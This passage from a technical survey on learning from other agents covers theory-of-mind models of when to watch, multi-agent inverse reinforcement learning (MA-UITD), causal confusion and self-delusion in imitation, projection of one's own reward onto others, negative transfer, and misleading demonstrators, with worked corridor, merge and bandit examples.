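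The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Mirzaei and colleagues tuned its settings by grid search but took the settings for OUCB and TUCB from earlier papers. They also didn't test several social learners watching one another. The method's biggest limitation is that it compares choices in a single state. In the corridor, a learner needs to know which action a policy takes first and also where the policy leads, which the scores don't include.

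### When watching is worth its cost

The learners above give up nothing to watch other agents, but in practice watching takes time that a learner could spend acting. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide whether watching is worth the time. "Theory of mind" means reasoning about what another agent wants and believes.

In a treasure hunt game, a player has to reach one of three chests. Red or blue barriers block some of the chests, and only one wizard of each colour has the amulet that opens barriers of that colour. A second player knows where the amulets are but may want a different chest. At each step, the first player either moves or watches the second player take one step, which carries a smaller penalty than moving.

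The model infers the second player's likely goals from its moves so far and simulates what it would do next. For each possible goal g, it finds the best number of steps T to watch:

U(watch) = Σ_g P(g) max_T [−T × cost of watching − cost of the remaining route]

The full version also averages over the second player's possible beliefs. The first player watches only if U(watch) is higher than the value of acting immediately, which is the negative of the expected route cost without watching.

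For example, suppose that going to the wrong wizard loses 12 points and that two wizards are equally likely to be the right one, so guessing loses 6 points on average. Watching the second player for two steps loses 2 points and reveals the right wizard, but only if the second player needs the same amulet. Watching is worthwhile if the probability that it needs the same amulet is above one third. The second player can therefore be useful even if it wants a different chest, as long as it needs the same amulet.

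The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. In one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average. Adding two more blue wizards raised this to 7.0, because it took longer to see which wizard the second player was heading for. When the second player turned toward a chest that didn't require an amulet, people soon stopped watching.

Ying and colleagues also compared their full model with simpler ones. The full model spent 76.7 points per game, close to the 77.4 that people spent. A model that always assumed the other player shared its goal spent 83.7, and one that watched until the other player reached a wizard or stopped moving spent 86.0. However, participants knew that the other player was an expert, so they never had to judge its skill. The players also couldn't get in each other's way.

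### Preference and expectation

Suppose two drivers arrive at a merge together. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, and a driver who waits gets 0. If both go, they collide and each loses L. An observer has watched one of the drivers at many such merges and seen that driver go half the time.

Under the soft-optimal rule, this driver must value going and waiting equally. L must then be 1 if the driver expects others to wait half the time, and 9 if the driver expects them to wait 90% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore come from a driver who hardly minds collisions or from one who fears them but trusts others to wait.

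Agents with the same preferences can also behave differently because they expect different things of others. Suppose L = 3 and β = 2 for everyone. A driver who thinks that others choose at random goes only 12% of the time, while one who expects others to go 12% of the time goes 74% of the time. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, because an agent at level k assumes that the others reason at level k − 1.

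In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each agent chooses soft-optimally given correct expectations about the others. In one equilibrium, both drivers behave alike and each goes about 34% of the time. But there is also an equilibrium in which one driver goes about 87% of the time and the other less than 1%. The first driver looks bold and the second timid, although they have the same preferences.

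### How MA-UITD separates the two

*MA-UITD* adapts ITD learning to agents who act at the same time. The state s covers all the agents, and agent i's reward depends on the state s′ that their joint action leads to: rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′) · wᵢ.

1. *Average over the others' actions.* Agent i can't see what the others are about to do, so the successor features of its own action aᵢ are an average weighted by its belief μᵢ:

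   Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ μᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. At the merge, one feature records getting through first and the other records a collision. A driver who expects the other to wait 75% of the time has Ψ̄(go) = (0.75, 0.25). With preferences (1, −3), going is worth 0, the same as waiting.

2. *Fit the recorded actions.* The agent chooses soft-optimally with values q = Ψ̄ᵢ · wᵢ. If there are only a few actions, the ordinary cloning loss is enough. With steering angles, the denominator of the soft-optimal rule would cover infinitely many actions, so the method compares the recorded action with K sampled alternatives:

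   L_NCE = −E log [ exp(q⁺/τ) / (exp(q⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(qₖ⁻/τ)) ]

The recorded action has value q⁺, the alternatives have values qₖ⁻, and τ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. If the recorded action has a value of 2, two alternatives have values of 1 and 0, and τ = 1, the fraction is 0.67. A penalty keeps wᵢ sparse, as in ITD learning.

3. *Make the features add up.* The unilateral ITD loss is

   L_UITD = E ‖ Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Φ(s′) − γΨ̄ᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ‖²

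"Unilateral" means that Ψ̄ᵢ takes only agent i's own action as input. The other agents' recorded actions influenced s′, so averaging over many records also averages over their behaviour.

4. *Alternate between steps 2 and 3.* Agent i's inferred reward is then Φ(s) · wᵢ. Like ITD learning, the method uses only stored records, and it doesn't need a model of the other agents.

Strategic assumptions affect only μᵢ, which is the others' actual policy in an equilibrium and their policy at level k − 1 in level-k reasoning. The features and preferences have the same form in both cases.

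However, the published training procedure assumes that each agent's belief matches what the others really did, so it can't represent a mistaken belief. Suppose the drivers who go 74% of the time because they expect others to be cautious meet each other. The method would assume that each expects the other to go 74% of the time. To explain why they still go, it would have to infer either that they slightly enjoy collisions or that they value getting through first about ten times as much as they really do. *MA-UITD* leaves inferring beliefs together with rewards to future work. Under the present assumption, the training loss treats the other agents much as single-agent ITD learning would if it counted them as part of the environment.

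The two losses also have less obvious side effects. In the experiments with continuous actions, the alternatives in step 2 are actions that the same agent took at other times, so the loss measures how much more likely an action is in this state than in general. A driver who steers slightly left in every state would therefore seem to have no preference for steering left.

In step 3, a driver who goes at a merge sometimes collides and sometimes finds a clear road, depending on the other driver. The loss compares both outcomes with the same Ψ̄(go), so it is smallest when the two outcomes look equally rewarding. Sharing Φ between the drivers counteracts this because the other driver's records group the outcomes differently.

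### Simulated games and foraging mice

*MA-UITD* reports results for three simulated games. In Simple Spread, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep another agent away from a landmark. In Gems, each agent can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. Gems is a general-sum game, meaning one agent's gain needn't be the other's loss.

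The comparison methods were MA-AIRL, an adversarial method that has to practise in the environment, and MAMQL, which resembles IQ-Learn and handles only discrete actions. The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards in held-out records, averaged over three runs:

| Game | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.83 |
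| Simple Push, adversary | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Simple Push, other agent | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Gems | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Its policies also earned the highest returns in the discrete versions. In Gems, the demonstrations were half cooperative and half competitive. The agents using the learned policies scored 2.95 on average, compared with 3.58 for the experts and 2.59 for MAMQL. About 45% of the gems these agents collected were purple, while MA-AIRL's agents never collected one. With continuous actions, the adversary in Simple Push did much worse than the expert (−2.29 against −0.06).

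The method was then applied to recordings of five pairs of mice that had to enter the same zone to get a reward. Over training, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The inferred reward could depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between them. For leaders it depended mostly on their own position, while for followers it rose sharply when the partner was close. The difference between followers and leaders at a short distance was statistically significant (P = 0.026).

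This fits the idea that leaders head for particular places and followers try to stay near their partner. But the mice were rewarded only for being in the same zone, and a sum of separate terms for position and distance can't fully express that condition. The followers' apparent preference for being near their partner may partly approximate it. With five pairs and no independent measure of what the mice wanted, we can't tell from these data whether it does.

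### Compatible rewards

*MA-UITD* looks for a set of rewards compatible with the records, meaning that each agent's recorded actions score better than alternatives given its belief about the others. The paper doesn't claim to find the true rewards, and it cites Freihaut and Ramponi for the result that demonstrations in general-sum games don't determine the rewards uniquely without further assumptions.

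In a country where everyone drives on the left, the drivers may like the left side, or they may only want to avoid collisions and expect everyone else to keep left. Either way, no driver has a reason to move to the right while the others stay on the left. No number of recordings of orderly traffic can distinguish the two explanations, because the recordings never show what a driver does when the others keep right. If the country changed its rule, drivers who only want to avoid collisions would switch as soon as they expected the others to, while drivers who like the left side would have to give it up.

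## How learning fails when objectives differ

A learner that misunderstands why everyone drives on the left can still drive safely until the rule changes. Other misunderstandings reduce its reward immediately, and these are more likely when the demonstrators' goals differ from the learner's or from one another's.

### Averaging over goals

Suppose 100 demonstrators each start in cell 3 of the corridor and walk straight to a coin. Ninety want the red coin and ten want the green one. The learner's own reward is 1 for green and −1 for red, so walking right is worth 0.9 to it. A clone of the pooled records steps left from cell 3 with probability 0.9. Only red-seekers ever appear in cell 2 and only green-seekers in cell 4, so after its first step the clone keeps going the same way. Its expected value from cell 3 is

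0.9 × [0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1] = −0.72

where the first 0.9 is the discount. Every demonstrator did what was best for itself, but the clone pursues each goal in proportion to its popularity. Always choosing the most likely action, which helped the chess networks, would be even worse here. The clone would go to the red coin every time, for a value of −0.9.

Inferring a single reward from the pooled records doesn't help either. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values red at 100 and green at 97.6 would go left from cell 3 about 90% of the time, and from cells 2 and 4 it would almost always take the nearer coin. This agent fits the pooled behaviour very well, although no demonstrator wants both coins. A learner that planned using this agent's reward would also walk left and get −0.9.

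The remedy is to model the demonstrators separately and evaluate each one's policy by the learner's own preferences. In the corridor, GPI would go right even if only one of the 100 demonstrators had done so. Filos and colleagues found that ΨΦ-learning clearly outperformed cloning in the highway simulation where drivers' goals differed. But the learner needs reliable tags, or some way to recover them, and it needs rewards of its own. In the corridor, it has to collect the red coin once to find out that it dislikes red coins.

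### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

Tags separate one driver from another, but the same driver may also act differently for reasons that the records leave out. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give an example based on drone footage of a highway. The footage doesn't show tail lights. The car in front slows down half the time. The demonstrator can see its tail light and accelerates only when that car isn't slowing, which keeps the right distance every time. A clone learns only that the driver accelerates half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns half the demonstrator's reward.

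The slowing of the front car is a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and its outcome, and it misleads inverse reinforcement learning too. In the footage, the distance was right whether or not the driver accelerated. An analyst who ignored the tail light would estimate that every policy is perfect, even one that always accelerates, which would keep the right distance only half the time. Because the driver took each action equally often, ITD learning would estimate that the driver values them equally. A hidden destination has the same effect, because it influences both the lane a driver chooses and whether that lane is right.

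Cloning can sometimes still work if the learner chooses its inputs carefully. Bareinboim and colleagues check each action using a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which others. An action passes if either the learner's later actions make it irrelevant to the outcome, or the learner's inputs account for every link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. If every action passes, cloning from those inputs matches the demonstrator's performance. In the drone footage, the decision to accelerate meets neither condition. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an efficient way to run this check over a sequence of actions.

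Bareinboim and colleagues tested this method of choosing inputs on four diagrams, with 10,000 random environments for each. Where imitation was possible, the method left an average gap of 0.04–0.05% between the clone and the demonstrator. Using every observed variable, or only those that directly influence the demonstrator, left gaps of up to 0.27%. In one diagram, including the extra variable made the clone worse. These gaps are all small, so hidden confounders don't always do much damage. The confounder in the tail-light example halves the reward because the right action depends entirely on information missing from the footage. A larger obstacle is that someone has to supply the diagram, including the links to unrecorded variables.

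### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

A clone can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light, because drivers usually keep braking for several moments. On the road, the light comes on only after the clone brakes, so a clone that waits for the light never starts braking. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on what it sees on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

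This failure can occur even when everyone has the same goal, but it matters here because a learner that mistakes the cause of an action will also misread the preference behind it. Tests on held-out records don't reveal the mistake, because the light predicts braking just as well there.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced it by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, this made the clone better at predicting held-out actions and worse at playing. They also cite driving simulations by Wang and colleagues (2019), in which adding the car's past positions improved prediction but cut the distance driven from 269 to 145. Collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 on average, though with a wide spread.

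Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and favour the inputs used in high-return runs. With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, so the method scores each input separately instead of trying every combination. On the two control tasks, it identified the true causes within tens of episodes. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one of them.

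The method needs inputs that separate causes from symptoms. When de Haan and colleagues mixed together the inputs of one control task, performance fell. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to separate the contents of the image, and this step lowered the scores somewhat.

The search is also harder when objectives differ, because it relies on returns from the demonstrator's task, and a learner with another goal can measure only its own returns. It can use these to learn which inputs make the copied behaviour useful to itself, but those may not be the inputs that caused the demonstrator's behaviour.

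Other remedies replace those returns with different information:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from stored records alone, but it assumes that the misleading input is the previous action.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use control over the starting state to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a true cause.
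- *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked.

None of this extra information comes with ordinary recordings of strangers.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model with memory might be able to work out the hidden context from what has happened so far. For instance, if a driver has passed three exits, the destination is probably further on. This kind of inference works well for predicting a demonstrator, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can fail once the model chooses the actions itself.

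In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize, so in the records every opened box contains a prize. A model trained on these records has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. The researchers call this error self-delusion.

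A model that mistakes its own actions for a demonstrator's may not correct the mistake even when those actions fail. They also consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. A demonstrator who knows the best arm chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, arm 3 becomes a third as likely to be the best, relative to each other arm. If the demonstrator had chosen arm 3, that choice would make it six times as likely. A model that treats its own pull as the demonstrator's applies both factors, so it raises its estimate for arm 3 from 20% to 33% after a losing pull, when the correct estimate is about 8%.

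In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that made the error of treating its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong arm twice. A version that learned only from the results of its choices settled on the best arm in all three runs. This correction treats each of the model's actions as an intervention, meaning an action set from outside, which is not evidence about what caused it.

The model can make the correction only if it has learned how the hidden context influences the demonstrator. Ortega and colleagues show that it can learn this when the demonstrator can be queried during training. The model acts, the demonstrator reveals what it would have done in the same position, and training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action while the episode continues from the model's own action. This method can't be used with demonstrators who won't answer such queries, such as strangers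 on the road. However, the problem is small when the observations make the context obvious, as when a car's destination is written on its side.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks where the context becomes clear as an episode goes on. They prove that methods that practise in the environment, even without a demonstrator to ask, are better suited to such tasks than methods that learn only from recorded demonstrations. Practice teaches the learner to recover from its early mistakes. Without it, a learner often repeats its past actions.

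ΨΦ-learning avoids self-delusion about its own goal because it estimates its preferences from rewards, not from its past actions. Models of latent intentions can supply some of the missing context, but a learner that inferred its own intention from its past actions would still suffer from self-delusion.

### Judging others by one's own reward

Projection is the mistake of assuming that others value things as the learner does. The learner from the first example, which dislikes red, might see a demonstrator walk to the red coin and conclude that the demonstrator had come to harm. If the learner wanted to help, it would block the demonstrator's way to the coin.

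GPI also scores other agents' behaviour by the learner's reward, but only to estimate what a policy would be worth to the learner. This becomes projection if the learner then treats that estimate as a measure of what the demonstrator gets.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, deliberately build agents that judge others in this way. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to predict the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. These predictions are used to compute a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how others are doing. The agents see one another's observations and actions but not their rewards, much as in the setting of Filos and colleagues.

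Judging others by one's own reward works well when everyone has the same reward function. In the game Escape Room, some agents must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the others can leave and gain 10. Ordinary learners never pull it. The best of the agents that judged others by their own reward reached the highest possible group return, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In a game of harvesting apples without exhausting them, agents that could see the true rewards produced more.

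Mohamed and colleagues then made the rewards differ in Clean Up, where five agents eat apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. Two of the agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. The table gives the return of the poorest agent, averaged over eight runs:

| Social preference | True rewards visible | Others judged by own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gains when others do well | 1 | 101 |
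| Weighs its own outcome against others' | 16 | 121 |
| Dislikes being ahead or behind | 117 | 224 |

Projection seems to have produced fairer groups without lowering total returns, which were similar in both columns. But the columns differ in more than the source of the rewards. For example, the method behind the 224 also estimates each agent's future returns, unlike the method behind the 117.

The test also couldn't show much harm from projection. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others in every group, including the groups that could see the true rewards. Since no group acted on the difference in values, being unable to see it did no harm. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with agents that strongly dislike being ahead and can see the true rewards.

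The difference was also mild, because everyone still liked apples. If one agent of each kind eats ten apples, the true returns are 20 and 10. The agent that values apples at 2 assumes both earned 20, and the other assumes both earned 10, so neither notices any inequality. With opposite tastes, as in the corridor, the learner would get even the direction of the other agent's preference wrong.

To address this, Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent use its own reward as a first estimate of the others' rewards, then correct that estimate using what they do. Suppose the learner begins 90% sure that a demonstrator shares its preference for green over red, and that a demonstrator steps toward its preferred coin 85% of the time. Three steps left from cell 3, in separate runs, would raise the probability that the demonstrator prefers red from 10% to 95%. This correction requires a model of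 how the demonstrator chooses, so the inferred rewards are again ambiguous.

### When demonstrators leave the learner worse off

Negative transfer means a learner does worse with demonstrations than it would without them. In ΨΦ-learning, the learner and the demonstrators share one set of reward features, so demonstrations can harm the learner through those features even if it never copies the demonstrators.

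Suppose the algorithm has only one feature for the corridor. A feature of 1 for collecting red and −1 for collecting green can explain all 100 demonstrators, with a positive weight for red-seekers and a negative one for green-seekers. But no weight on this feature fits the reward of a learner that gets 1 for either coin. After the learner has collected each coin once, its best-fitting weight is 0, so it predicts no reward anywhere.

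The agent's own experience can't easily repair this. The reward loss changes the features in proportion to the weight, so a weight of zero leaves them unchanged, and Q-learning can't raise a value that is always multiplied by zero. An ordinary Q-learner would have solved the task quickly. Collecting one coin more often than the other would move the weight away from zero, and a second feature would remove the problem. But nobody can be sure in advance how many features a new goal will need, and larger feature sets take more data and computation to train.

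The guarantee in Theorem 2 of Filos and colleagues reflects this danger because it depends on the largest reward error across all the agents, including those that are no use to the learner.

Demonstrators can also harm learning if even one of their policies is overestimated, and this becomes more likely with more demonstrators. If each useless policy has an independent 1% chance of looking better than the best option, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 such policies and 63% with 100. Taking the lower of two independent estimates for each policy would cut the 63% to about 1%, but the two estimates in ΨΦ-learning aren't independent.

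The learner could instead correct each policy's estimate using the rewards it gets while following that policy. But it would have to follow some bad policies to find out they are bad, which could be dangerous on a real road. The highway test with stationary cars showed no negative transfer, but it was an easy case.

### Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

A demonstrator may also have a reason to mislead. For example, a rival that wants the green coin for itself might walk left whenever the learner is watching. How much this harms the learner depends on how it uses its records of the rival's behaviour.

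A clone's value falls in proportion to the number of rivals. If k of the 100 demonstrators are rivals who walk left and the rest walk right, the clone's value from cell 3 is 0.9 − 0.018k for a learner that likes green and dislikes red. A clone that instead always picks the most likely action keeps the full 0.9 until the rivals are in the majority, and then it gets −0.9. This is weak protection if one rival can submit records under many tags.

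If its value estimates are accurate, GPI performs no worse however many rivals there are. A rival can pretend to prefer red, but that doesn't change how much reward the learner gets from red. It also can't fake the dynamics just by acting, because every transition the learner watches really happens. But it can choose which transitions the learner sees. If a rival drives well in every recorded state and never lets anyone record the states where its policy would cause a crash, the learner has to guess the policy's value in those states. One guess that is much too high may be enough to make the learner follow the policy there and crash. Learning from stored records is riskier still, because someone could add transitions that never happened, and the successor features would then predict false consequences.

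In the bandit experiments of Mirzaei and colleagues, the learner coped with companions that always chose badly or got worse over time, but none of them reacted to the learner. A rival that did react could choose well until the learner followed it, then switch to bad choices at the most damaging moment, before the learner's running estimate of its behaviour had adjusted.

A cautious learner could test a new demonstrator's policy where mistakes do little harm, and limit how much it risks on any one source. These precautions would delay the benefit of learning from honest demonstrators, and they wouldn't stop a rival from behaving well when little is at stake and badly when more is.

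### Which failures more data cures

More records help when the problem is missing data. If a demonstrator's policy looks too good because nobody has recorded what follows a particular action, only recordings of that action will lower the estimate.

More demonstrations only sometimes fix causal confusion. As de Haan and colleagues added demonstrations, clones that couldn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's performance. Clones that could see it either needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. Extra records help if they include enough moments when the cause and the symptom don't occur together, such as when a driver starts to brake and the dashboard light is still off. These moments are a small share of ordinary driving, so a clone can ignore them and still predict well.

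Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix the other failures. With a million demonstrators in the same proportions, the clone's value is still −0.72. Projection also persists, because the learner never uses the others' choices to correct its model of their rewards. More data does not prevent deception either, because a deceiver can supply as much as the learner will accept.

Ortega and colleagues explain why even a very large collection of recordings doesn't, in general, solve the problem of hidden contexts. If the learner opens box 2 where the recorded demonstrator opened box 1, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a day when the prize was in box 2. Even with recordings of every possible sequence of actions and results, the learner can't tell which ones share a context unless it makes assumptions about what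 the hidden context might be.

Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit even for an observer who sees an agent's utility. In their medical example, more records of familiar patients can't narrow the range of possible preferences between the two treatments for patients on the second drug. By their formula, the range's width is twice the share of familiar patients whose blood pressure differs from the one the drug produces. That share is 60% in the example, so the width is 1.2. If the share were 5%, the width would be 0.1.
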